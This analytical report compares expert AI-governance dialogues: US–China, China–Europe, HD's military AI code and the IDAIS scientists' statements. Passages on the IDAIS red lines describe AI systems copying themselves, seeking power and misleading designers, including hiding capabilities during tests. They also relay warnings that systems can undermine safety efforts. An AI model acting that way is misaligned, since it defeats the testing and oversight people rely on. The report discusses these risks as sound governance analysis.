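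China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, gave the official position on the same day. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that he wanted all "relevant" weapon systems to remain under human control at all times. This resembles the Chinese glossary, which describes an autonomous weapon as "acceptable" only if people can intervene at any time. Control at all times sounds stricter than confirmation at a few critical points, but that depends on which weapons are relevant and whether "control" requires more than an ability to switch them off.

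The Geneva talks could not produce an exchange like the one between the two glossaries, because the United States did not attend. The countries that attended reached no consensus on how to respond to military AI. According to Klare, the proposals ranged from exchanging information to a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, and Russia opposed anything binding. Better definitions would not have removed that disagreement, because Russia's representative could have understood the proposed ban and still rejected it.

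Professions also use words differently. Before the Geneva meeting, UNODA (2026) held a webinar on how technical experts and policymakers understand terms such as accuracy, predictability and human control. An engineer could call the ship-recognition system in the earlier illustration 95% accurate even though about 91% of its warnings were false. A diplomat might wrongly take this to mean that 95% of the warnings were correct. Chinese and European lawyers might share this misunderstanding without noticing, which is another reason for the China–Europe dialogue to include more engineers.

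Governments also have an interest in how AI risk is defined. In an essay published by CISS in September 2025, Dong Ting argued that uncertainty about the technology had turned risk assessment into "strategic gamesmanship". In her account, the American emphasis on existential risk from the most advanced models makes American companies essential to any solution. Europe's emphasis on ethics builds on its experience as a regulator, while China says that no small group of countries should monopolise the governance of AI risks. Her description of the United States fits some AI companies and researchers better than its government. Xiao wrote in 2026 that talk of "winning the AI race" dominates many policy discussions in Washington. But Dong's argument helps explain why a single definition is hard to negotiate even when everyone understands the alternatives.

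Officials may have to try to agree on shared definitions anyway. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* puts this first among the tasks of a proposed permanent channel between the two governments. The paper also proposes using the channel to share information about AI incidents regularly. Academics can have a useful conversation while disagreeing about what an incident is, but parallel definitions are not enough for duty officers, who need to know when to call their counterparts.

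Chinese experts were still discussing some of the basic terms after the Geneva meeting. On 1 July, CISS held a seminar in Beijing with participants from several institutions, including China's Academy of Military Sciences and the UN's disarmament research institute (CISS, 2026). One question was how to understand meaningful human control, although CISS had published a definition almost two years earlier.

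## The US–China expert dialogues on AI

The parallel glossaries come from a series of talks that began more than four years before the China–Europe one. The Brookings Institution and CISS held the first round in October 2019 and the fourteenth in February 2026, so the series has continued under Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Trump again. CISS hosts both series and brings some of the same experts to both, which makes the US–China talks a useful guide to where the China–Europe ones could go.

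### How the dialogue began

Members of both teams described the early years in a public Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). According to Xiao Qian, the idea came up in July 2019 after a special session on AI at the World Peace Forum, a security conference hosted by Tsinghua. Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the first round took place three months later.

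Chris Meserole, one of the founders on the American side, said that people in both capitals were then talking about an AI arms race, while the two governments barely discussed the subject with each other. He feared that each government would watch the other's military investments, assume the worst and build up in response, until they stumbled into a conflict neither wanted. The founders chose a bilateral format because Meserole believed that norms against nuclear proliferation had begun between the leading powers and then spread to other countries.

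The group published nothing in its first few years, which Meserole thought made people more willing to talk. He also credited the dinners and conversations between sessions. By the time the pandemic forced the meetings online, many participants already knew each other. The five most recent rounds took place in person, in third countries.

| Round | Date | Place | Size | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
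| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | More than 30 | Terms, scenarios, cooperation on governance |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | More than 30 | Began with the risks of advanced AI |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | Nearly 40 | Risk terms, ranking risks, AI in military command |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | More than 30 | Risk tiering, non-state actors, loss of control, nuclear weapons |
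| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | More than 40 | Loss of control, misuse, nuclear and biological security |

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, leads the American team. R. David Edelman, now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, have both worked in the US government. On the Chinese side, Fu still attended in February 2025, CISS's director Da Wei spoke in Dubai, and Xiao has been involved from the start. These people know how their governments work and can probably get a former colleague to read a memo, but a team full of former officials also faces the autonomy dilemma that Jones described.

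Kahl also said the dialogue would not be possible without the Minderoo Foundation. Andrew Forrest, the foundation's founder, said it was funding the work.

### Memos and mixed teams

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other on subjects such as how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these were among the most useful things the group did. If Americans believe that Chinese developers don't understand the weaknesses of military AI and will rush it into service, they have a reason to cut corners too, and the same is true in reverse. Reading a competent memo from the other side weakens that reason, but only somewhat, because the armed forces may deploy a system even if scholars understand its weaknesses.

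The scenarios also became more ambitious. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in the Brookings webinar that the group began with simple hypothetical cases. Its first attempt included one about AI and nuclear weapons, which the participants were able to discuss. Schneider wrote her cases so that nobody could tell whose system had failed. In later games, Chinese and American experts sat on the same team and tried to contain a conventional war that an AI error threatened to make worse. The published accounts of the China–Europe exercises describe nothing as elaborate.

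The two sides sometimes took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices revealed what each feared most. She designed the games around dangers that both countries share. This makes agreement more likely, since almost everyone in a mixed team will want to avoid an accidental war. A game about a deliberate attack, or about whether to believe the other side's explanation, would be a harder test of how much the participants agree.

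### From military AI to advanced AI

According to Xiao, in its first five years the group worked on identifying risks, writing the glossary, and looking for common ground on military AI. The military discussions covered how weapons identify targets, whether they comply with international law, and the quality of their training data. Chinese and European experts discussed similar subjects in 2024.

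The US–China agenda was already widening by then. CISS (2024) listed the subjects of the Bali meeting as terms, scenarios and cooperation on governance. The later Venice round opened with a session on "advanced AI risks" (CISS, 2024). In Munich in February 2025, the experts ranked AI risks, then did an exercise on AI in military command. CISS (2025) described two exercises in Dubai, one about non-state actors and the other about AI systems that behave inconsistently.

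Participants in the two-day fourteenth round discussed loss of control in more depth. CISS reported that they considered how to prevent it through alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. They also covered risk tiering, misuse, nuclear and biological security, and recent policy in both countries. CISS did not report any specific agreement on these topics.

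Discussion of the wider agenda revealed a difference over artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in all areas. At the time of the webinar, Hass had the impression that the Chinese experts were more sceptical about when, or whether, it would arrive. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, said he did not think the current technology would lead to AGI. Dong Ting suggested two reasons for the difference: intelligence in Chinese philosophy tends to be seen as something built up through experience and never completed, and Chinese start-ups have to make money sooner than American ones, so they concentrate on applications.

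The commercial reason is more convincing. Xiao said Chinese scientists argued fiercely among themselves about AGI, which would be odd if a shared philosophy explained their views. Schneider thought the definition mattered less than what leaders believe. A president who thinks a system is intelligent enough may let it influence a decision about war, whether or not researchers would call it AGI.

Lu returned to the subject in a report CISS posted in August 2026. He describes the American path as "model-centric", with a few large companies trying to build ever more capable models. China, in his account, is spreading computing power and AI applications through the whole economy and treats general intelligence as a kind of infrastructure. He sees the American path as faster but more likely to get stuck on one technical approach, and the Chinese path as steadier but harder to coordinate. If he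 is right, the two governments may also worry about different things, since the danger from a single very powerful model would seem more urgent to a country racing to build one.

### What a risk-tiering framework does

A risk-tiering framework sorts AI systems by level of danger and sets precautions for each level. Two governments that disagree about AI in general might still agree that a few kinds of system need strict controls and leave the rest alone.

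CISS has not published the framework the experts discussed in Dubai, but Xiao gives an example in a later Chinese report by CISS. She wants the decision to open a model to depend on what that model can do, instead of a general argument over whether models should be open or closed. Before publishing a model, its developer would test it for dangerous abilities, check how non-experts might misuse it, and bring in outside specialists. A model that offers general reasoning or help with programming could be open to everyone. The developer would restrict a model if testing showed that it could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or was highly capable of deception.

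A developer could release a model in stages, first to researchers, then to a limited group of customers, and then to the public. It could also wait to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, until safety research had caught up. For instance, it might publish one model's weights after biologists found that the model gave a novice no meaningful help with a weapon, then keep the next, more capable model on its own computers and check who was using it.

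The order of these steps matters because a company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so moving the model to a stricter tier then does little good.

Xiao lists help with programming among the abilities that developers could release openly, yet she counts cyberattacks among the main forms of misuse, and a model that is good at one will often be good at the other. A workable framework would need a threshold for these abilities and a test that both countries trusted. Otherwise, China and the United States could adopt identical tiers and place the same model in different ones.

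Comparing such tests could reveal how advanced each country's models are. But in their memo on Track II topics, Guest and Williams list lessons about testing models before release among the subjects that experts can discuss fairly safely. The two teams could therefore compare methods without sharing their results.

Tiers based on a model's abilities would do little to prevent the accidents that the China–Europe experts studied. Software that recognises ships cannot help anyone build a weapon, so it would be placed in the lowest tier, even though an error in it might lead a warship's officers to fire on a fishing boat. The EU's approach, which ranks systems by their use, would identify that risk more easily. A framework that covered both advanced models and military software would probably have to classify systems by what they can do and where people intend to use them.

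### Can the two countries cooperate against misuse?

In January 2026, members of both teams published four short essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. An earlier joint collection had opened with Sisson's essay in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. This time the authors addressed each other directly, which makes their disagreements easier to see.

Chan's opening essay in *AI risks from non-state actors* is the most optimistic of the four from the American side. Kyle Chan argues that American and Chinese companies develop most of the world's leading models, so the two countries are unusually able to limit misuse. Both would also suffer from an attack on a power grid or a bank. He makes three proposals:

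- **Common safety guidelines.** The two countries would agree on what models should refuse to help with, so that criminals could not simply switch to the more permissive country's models. Chan calls this switching "safety arbitrage".
- **Shared information about attempted misuse.** This could include patterns of behaviour, the attackers' likely aims and possible suspects. China and the United States have cooperated to a limited extent on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs.
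- **Emergency contacts.** If attackers disguised an operation to look like the work of the other government, officials could check before retaliating.

The second proposal may be the hardest. Sharing a request that got past a model's safeguards would help engineers repair them, but it could also help others get past them. The two governments would also have to agree on who counts as a non-state actor, and each might suspect that the other was protecting some of the hackers it was supposed to report.

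Michael O'Hanlon, the other American author, thinks Chan's proposals are sensible but doubts that they are enough. Laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than nuclear plants because they lack a large, distinctive footprint, and states have never managed to create a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon expects controls to work only if the major powers stop using advanced technologies against each other. He therefore ends by proposing a political settlement between China and Taiwan.

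Qi Haotian, of Peking University, takes nearly the opposite view from O'Hanlon on whether cooperation depends on politics. He thinks the two countries can cooperate without first agreeing on political values if they keep to specific problems, such as attacks on hospitals or financial systems. He would begin with small steps, including similar safeguards in both countries and technical exchanges between regulators. Such steps will remain marginal until relations improve if O'Hanlon is right, but Qi's view implies that waiting would mean forgoing the only cooperation available.

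Qi's third condition is that safety measures must not hold back development, particularly in poorer countries. This is compatible with Chan's guidelines as long as a company can block dangerous answers without restricting the model's other uses. That is harder with open models, because users can remove the safeguards. Withholding the model may then be the only reliable way to keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it, but this would also keep the model from the developing countries Qi wants to help.

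The fourth author, Zheng Lefeng, calls cooperation between the two countries necessary but "far from sufficient". He compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments limited by controlling scarce materials, making each state responsible for the companies and people on its territory, and agreeing that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, so the first method does not transfer well. The other two seem easier to adapt, since a state can regulate its AI companies and condemn AI-enabled terrorism without controlling every computer.

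Zheng and Chan both worry about criminals moving to the least regulated system, but they draw different conclusions. Chan wants to close the gap in regulation between China and the United States. Zheng points out that this would still leave other countries, and wants the two governments to agree on red lines and then take them to regional bodies and the United Nations. Chan's approach would be quicker and would cover most of today's strongest models, but Zheng's allows for the possibility that someone in another country might build or copy a dangerous one.

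The authors' hopefulness does not divide by country, although the Chinese authors look further beyond the US and China, Qi to development in poorer countries and Zheng to the United Nations. A poll described in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* found a different division, between veterans of official US–China dialogues and people in Track II talks. Both groups rated twelve possible topics for the two governments, and both broadly thought cooperation would be valuable. But the veterans gave only two topics, one of them nuclear risk, a better than even chance of a productive official dialogue. The veterans may be too pessimistic, but they have sat through failed negotiations and know more than most people about how they fail.

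### The Chinese reports

In March 2026, CISS published its own report on the subject, *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors*, with six chapters, all by Chinese authors. It includes Qi's and Zheng's contributions under almost the same titles as in the Brookings collection but omits the essays by Chan and O'Hanlon, so its Chinese readers get two replies without the essay they answer.

The other chapters of the CISS report contain more demanding proposals. Lu wants a binding agreement modelled on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, with minimum standards for reviewing open models and money to help countries meet them. The comparison is optimistic, because anyone with enough computing power can modify an open model, whereas only a handful of companies made the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

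Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, argues that AI makes terrorist propaganda and recruitment cheaper while governments have to spend more on detecting them. Large countries have useful intelligence and software for analysing it but fear that sharing either would expose secrets. Sun still suggests that China, the United States and Europe jointly develop tools for recognising extremist recruitment. He also suggests that cloud companies check who is training large models on their computers, an idea borrowed from an American export-control programme that vets customers. The programme is a surprising source for a Chinese scholar who says American controls serve mainly to win the technology competition. Sun wants governments to supervise their own open-model companies first, which would include China's.

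Xiao thinks there is now largely international agreement that AI-enabled disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term risks, and that attacks with weapons of mass destruction are less likely but could be far worse. She sees disagreement over whether to judge a risk by the attacker's intentions or by its effects on the wider system. She also complains that the recent shift from "AI safety" towards "AI security" in Britain and the United States has made cooperation harder, because governments then treat more of the subject as a matter of national rivalry.

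The August report, dated June 2026, has five essays on broader US–China relations. CISS published it after the two heads of state agreed to start an official AI dialogue. Two of the authors give different advice about military subjects. Sun recommends deepening existing principles on military AI and not rushing into substantive military talks. He would start with the leaders' earlier agreement on human control of nuclear weapons and ask Britain, France and Russia to join it. Meanwhile, experts could discuss which other strategic weapons it might cover. Qi wants the two countries to consider making military AI a core subject of their security talks, on a par with nuclear weapons.

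Qi also makes the report's most practical proposal, an emergency channel used only to establish whether an apparent AI failure is real, how far it extends, and whether someone has faked it. Officials would exchange a short form covering the time, the affected sector, their confidence about who was responsible, any signs of deception, and what they were doing to contain the problem. They would leave blame for later. The same form would suit the incidents at sea in the China–Europe scenarios, where the first few hours matter most and neither government may yet know what happened.

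Dong applies similar reasoning to fake videos. Someone can make a convincing one in minutes, while a forensic check may take days or weeks. She recalls that one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis took almost twelve hours to receive and decode. The two governments later set up a hotline to communicate faster. Dong wants today's governments to use their contacts to gain a few hours before responding to a suspicious video. She also proposes compatible labels that show where AI-generated content came from.

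Her third proposal is for each country to publish more authoritative documents in a form that AI models can read. This could improve the models' answers about disputed subjects, but it would also help governments get their own version of events into those answers. Dong writes that disinformation has "barely entered the conversation" between the two countries. The Brookings–CISS group had included it in at least one scenario, so she may mean that nobody has treated it as a subject for cooperation.

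### Other US–China talks

The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA), a Beijing organisation for unofficial diplomacy, runs a separate AI dialogue. Its third meeting took place by video in February 2025, two weeks after the twelfth Brookings–CISS round. According to CPIFA (2025), the Chinese team included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and a senior vice-president of the technology company Baidu. Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, led the Americans. CPIFA reported only that both sides considered AI governance important and were willing to keep talking. Xue Lan of Tsinghua took part in this dialogue and in both of CISS's series, so counting dialogues overstates the number of independent Chinese voices.

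AI is a smaller part of the talks on strategic stability organised by the Grandview Institute, a Chinese think tank, and Inter Mediate, a British conflict mediator. Participants at the third meeting, in Beijing in December 2025, discussed deterrence, crisis prevention and how AI affects nuclear security, according to CUSEF (2025), the Hong Kong foundation that supported it. The Americans included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and James Ellis, a former commander of US nuclear forces. The Chinese side included Sun Xiangli, from the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, and Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel. This group has more direct experience relevant to AI and nuclear command than most AI dialogues could assemble.

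The Grandview talks also show that a mediator can attract very senior people to a dialogue about military risk. HD has a similar role in the China–Europe talks, so that role probably doesn't explain why nobody of Mullen's rank has appeared in their readouts.

Two other channels include AI on broader agendas. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a Track II dialogue on the digital economy, whose eighth meeting also covered semiconductors and mobile networks. The discussions were off the record, but the organisers published an agreed text and a list of delegation members. Confidential talks can therefore leave a fuller public record than the China–Europe talks have. In August 2026, Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, for a Track 1.5 dialogue with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's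 *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

### How the China–Europe series compares

| | US–China (Brookings and CISS) | China–Europe (HD and CISS) |
|---|---|---|
| First round | October 2019 | Probably early 2024 |
| Rounds by February 2026 | 14 | 5 |
| Size of the latest round | More than 40 | More than 20 |
| Senior figures | Former US under secretary of defence; former Chinese vice foreign minister | Mostly scholars, lawyers and HD staff |
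| Known funder | Minderoo Foundation | None |
| Publications by the hosts | Glossaries, joint essays and progress reports | One four-page summary |
| Longest gap since mid-2024 | Nine months | Twelve months |

The American series is ahead on every measure, although its lead in continuity is smaller than the number of rounds suggests. Both series paused after meeting in Munich in February 2025 and returned a year later, and the US–China group held only the Dubai round in between. That group had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's list of reports, or about two a year, and has met slightly more often since.

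The US–China dialogue differs most from the China–Europe series in its published output. Brookings and CISS both publish their own work, so a reader can compare an American definition or argument with a Chinese one. Participants have also discussed the dialogue's weaknesses in public. Xiao admitted that geopolitical tension had limited its progress, and Schneider said that the United States had published policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for comparable ones from China. CISS and HD acknowledge differences between Chinese and European experts in their published summary, but no European participant has given a similar public account of the China–Europe series.

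Minderoo also publicizes the US–China dialogue. In September 2025 it invited Xiao and Edelman to present their work in New York to an audience that included officials from the United States, Britain, Kenya and Denmark (CISS 2025). No known sponsor arranges such events for the China–Europe talks.

The agendas overlap more. Both groups studied decision-support systems and unintended escalation, and both discussed misuse by non-state actors in Munich in February 2026. The US–China group has gone further into loss of control and nuclear weapons. Europe has two nuclear powers, Britain and France, but no session on nuclear command appears in the China–Europe AI readouts, perhaps because HD discusses nuclear risks with Chinese experts elsewhere. The China–Europe series has been more specific in its scenarios about civilian ships and responsibility for weapons, and the hosts have published outlines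 of them.

### Interest, trust and uneven progress

Edelman thinks mutual interest sustains the American talks, not mutual trust, and this describes the two governments well. The dialogue continued through a pandemic, two changes of president and new sanctions, which Xiao said sometimes made meetings harder. In their proposal for an incident dialogue, Godek and Elmgren similarly wrote that official US–China channels can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value.

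Shared interest may explain why the experts come to the dialogues, but they also seem to need trust, which affects how much they say there. In the Brookings webinar, Xiao said that the two teams had come to trust each other, and Meserole described the dinners and private rules as ways of creating that trust. The scope of the dialogues has also widened. An unofficial group can take on a wider agenda because it does not have to produce an agreement, but it then has less time for each subject.

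The American series is much busier than the European one, probably in large part because it has a dedicated funder and a think tank on each side, and because Chinese experts attach importance to relations with Washington. Shared interest does not explain the difference, since China and Europe also have reason to fear accidents at sea and terrorists with capable AI models.

Hass has described progress over the seven years as "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, he said on the Brookings podcast, and then the dialogue suddenly became more productive. The publications fit this description, as very little appeared in the first years and a good deal has appeared since 2024. But the description is convenient for an organiser, because any disappointing meeting can count as preparation for a later success. Outsiders could test it only if the teams announced in advance what they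 hoped to finish and by when.

Hass's experience suggests that some patience with the China–Europe talks is reasonable. Their hosts published a summary a little over two years after the series began, and the Americans and Chinese also went a few years without publishing anything. The glossary, however, came from a working group on terminology that had a defined task and people assigned to it between rounds. Dong said that she joined the group in September 2023, and the first part of the glossary appeared the following August. CISS and HD have not announced a similar group.

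## Multilateral expert dialogues and other China–Europe channels

Before HD proposed talks on military AI to CISS, it had run a consultation that produced a draft code of conduct for military AI. Chinese experts also belong to a group of scientists who sign public statements about dangerous AI, and to a group of lawyers who discuss cyberattacks with European colleagues. All three efforts have produced more written material than the China–Europe series, partly because they chose different tasks.

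### HD's draft code of conduct

A code of conduct sets out how states or their armed forces should behave, usually without legally binding them. According to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD)'s *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*, the two-year consultation aimed to find out whether experts could agree on principles and limits for weapons and related systems with significant AI components. HD was especially interested in agreement among the countries with the most advanced technology.

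The Chinese, American, European and Latin American participants included people who had worked in intelligence, weapons design, the armed forces, diplomacy and law. Some had also attended UN conferences on autonomous weapons. HD wanted to avoid the public positions that countries take at those conferences.

The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's two introductions to the code explain its purpose but do not list its rules. The shorter one, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, reports that the experts agreed that "considering restrictions such as those outlined" could make these systems safer and escalation less likely. This is much weaker than endorsing the rules, since a Chinese or American expert could agree with it and still object to many of them.

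The low bar probably helped make a draft possible. HD also convened the consultation, so it could presumably publish the result as its own product. The China–Europe summary needed the consent of CISS, which does research for Chinese ministries and would have more to lose from a text limiting what the Chinese armed forces may do. The weapons designers may also have helped, because anyone proposing that a drone must break off an attack when its target is uncertain needs to know whether the drone can measure that uncertainty.

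The experts also wanted to know whether they could agree on limits, which they could find out by writing a draft. The China–Europe series has had a broader subject, which changed after four rounds. Its hosts could have used HD's weak form of endorsement if they had wanted a draft, so the lack of a draft seems at least partly deliberate.

Having more than two sides may have made the drafting easier. Guest and colleagues expected that participants from third countries would make Chinese and American experts less likely to see a meeting as a zero-sum contest, and would make the meeting less controversial at home. A proposal from a Latin American expert also comes from neither side, which isn't possible in a series with only Chinese and European participants. However, with more parties, more people can object to the text.

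HD wanted to find limits before military AI became so common that limiting it would be impractical. For some uses, such as intelligence analysis, it is probably too late. Experts can still propose rules for how officers use such software, but keeping it out of command posts is no longer realistic. This may also help explain why the China–Europe experts spent more time on confidence-building measures than on prohibitions.

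### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists and some governance experts, who discuss a subject in private and then publish a statement under their own names. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, supports the series and takes no money from companies' AI labs, according to its page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

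| Date | Place | Prominent signatories | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang | Register powerful models, audit developers, shut down systems that cross red lines |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | The four founders, Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying, Xue Lan | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | The four founders, Hinton, Mary Robinson | An international body to prepare for emergencies, safety assurance from developers, research on verification |
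| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Fu, Xue | Safety checks, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| 17–19 April 2026 | London | The four founders | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The first statement, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), contained much of what appeared in later statements. It proposed that governments require developers to register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to let outsiders audit its safety. Developers would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and every copy of a system that crossed a red line would have to be shut down.

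The scientists did not say in 2023 where the red lines were. In Beijing they proposed five. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- "unduly" increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
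- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The last line protects the other four, because testing whether a model helps with weapons is worthless if the model can detect the test and hide its capabilities. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot of room for argument, as does "appropriate human control" in the China–Europe summary. However, the statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to convince regulators that a system will not cross a line.

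The scientists also proposed enforcing the lines through an international audit of each country's rules. Developers from countries with inadequate rules would lose access to the global market. This might work well on a small country whose companies depend on exports, but it would be weaker against China and the United States, which have large domestic markets and could refuse the audit.

In Venice, the participants discussed what developers would have to prove. Gardels reproduces their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. A model would need only limited testing until it reached an "early-warning threshold", a level of ability suggesting that it might be close to a red line. Above the threshold, its developer would have to submit a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the system is unlikely to cause harm. Independent experts might have to approve the safety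 case before the developer could continue training.

The Venice group also wanted research on how one state could check another's claims without seeing its secrets, for example through audit trails in software or mechanisms built into AI chips. This problem makes confidence-building measures for military software difficult. The scientists were thinking of large civilian models, which need thousands of specialised chips. A program that a patrol boat uses to label ships needs far fewer, so chip monitoring would reveal little about it.

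### From red lines to damage control

The tone of the statements changed as the technology improved. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that the earlier statements placed most risks in the future, while the Shanghai statement warned that some systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, is not a neutral observer, because its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

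In Beijing, the scientists said that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. Two years later, in the London statement, published in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they wrote that some systems could execute offensive operations that had once required weeks of specialist work. They also expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. AI systems are therefore at least very close to crossing the Beijing red line, although one could argue that they have not crossed it because a person still has to start such an attack, so the system is not acting fully by itself.

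The London statement recommends that governments and developers agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and put them in a legal agreement instead of relying on voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get a new model first, so that they could repair the flaws it finds before attackers could use the model. Developers would also check the identity of people using the most capable models. Unlike the Beijing statement, which said that certain systems should not exist, the London statement does not mention red lines. It accepts that such systems exist and proposes controls on who gets them and when.

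The scientists treat biology as a slower version of the same problem. They want mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, so that someone who has designed a dangerous virus with AI cannot simply buy the parts. For open models, they recommend removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they admit this would only slow the spread of that knowledge.

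Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, but Yao and Zhang still signed a text that calls delays "particularly important" for such releases. The essays on non-state actors by Chinese and American experts, published three months earlier, were less specific about what developers of open models should do.

The London group discussed nearly the same subject as the fifth China–Europe round, held in Munich in February 2026. The London group published about a dozen recommendations, while CISS's readout of the Munich round lists only the questions discussed. The readout does not show whether the experts in Munich disagreed about the answers or had no reason to write them down.

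### What the two London texts disagree about

The signed London statement gives different figures in English and Chinese. The English version warns that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translation error, since Chinese groups large numbers in units of ten thousand and translators can easily drop or add a zero.

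A more important difference is in how the footnotes define non-state actors. The English footnote includes individuals, criminal groups and "other non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation, whose motives may include ideology and money.

A private company secretly paid by a government to break into foreign hospitals would seem to fit the English definition, because it is non-governmental, but not the Chinese one, because it has a government's authorisation. The signatories may not have noticed this difference. It does not affect the statement's general warning, but it would affect an agreement based on the statement. If China and the United States promised to share information about non-state attackers, for example, they could disagree about exactly the groups they most suspect each other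 of protecting.

### Signing in public and talking in private

Fynn Heide, Guest and Aird published advice for organisers of such dialogues on the day the first IDAIS statement came out. Heide had signed the statement and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. The three were less sure about hiding who attended than about hiding who said what. Secrecy makes it easier for some people to come and speak freely, but makes the meeting less credible to outsiders. One compromise is to name only some of the participants, which is roughly what CISS has done with the China–Europe talks.

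IDAIS separates its discussions from its statements so that participants can change their minds privately and the public sees only the text they were willing to sign. In Beijing and Venice, participants spent the first day on discussion and then presented the statement to officials or other policymakers.

A statement that names its signatories is much more useful as evidence than an anonymous one about what "experts" agreed. Guest and colleagues feared that Chinese and American developers might each neglect safety because they assumed the other side would. A Chinese developer who reads that Bengio and Russell support strict testing learns little about American companies. But if that developer's former professor has signed the same text, and an American developer can see this, both have a little less reason to make that assumption.

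Others can also quote a signed text years later and hold the signatories to it. The World Economic Forum (2025), for example, referred to the Beijing statement when it proposed its own "behavioural red lines". The London forecast about cyberattacks runs until April 2027, when anyone can check whether it was right.

Every signatory has to accept every sentence of a joint statement, so it shows only where they agree, not what someone insisted on removing. The method also selects people who already agree on a good deal. Toby Ord of Oxford, quoted by Silicon UK, found "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines in Beijing, which is to be expected among people worried enough about AI to attend. The Venice statement said experts agree that AI is likely to match or surpass human intelligence within decades. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant in the US–China dialogue, doubts that the current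 technology will produce such AI and might have found that statement hard to sign.

IDAIS's choice of subject also makes its statements easier to sign. Its main demands concern developers and regulators, and none deals with how a military commander should use AI. A computer scientist can recommend tests for a company's model without appearing to speak for an army. But if a researcher from a Chinese or Swedish defence institution signed a statement about errors in targeting software, foreign governments might read it as an official admission, even if it were only a personal opinion, and the researcher's employer might object.

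Private talks are therefore probably right for most China–Europe work on military AI. The hosts could still ask for signatures on something narrow, such as a recommendation on how navies should test ship-recognition software, and participants who could not sign could leave their names off.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes a broader case for leading with scientists, arguing that they can make the subject less political, partly because they are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than political leaders are. Its main example is the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio led with contributors from 30 countries. The report described what researchers did not know and avoided imposing a single definition of safety.

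The IDAIS statements are less cautious because they are calls for action, which too many qualifications would weaken. Chatham House also warned that politicians can reframe scientists' advice to suit themselves. For example, a Western government that wanted to keep out Chinese models could quote the London statement on open releases, while the Chinese government could quote the Beijing statement's call for inclusive multilateral institutions. Both could quote accurately without accepting the rest of what the statements say.

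### Who takes part

IDAIS has attracted more people from companies than the China–Europe series has, or at least has named more of them. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, a researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice, and a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun signed in Shanghai. These people can say whether a proposed test is practical, and some can order their staff to run it.

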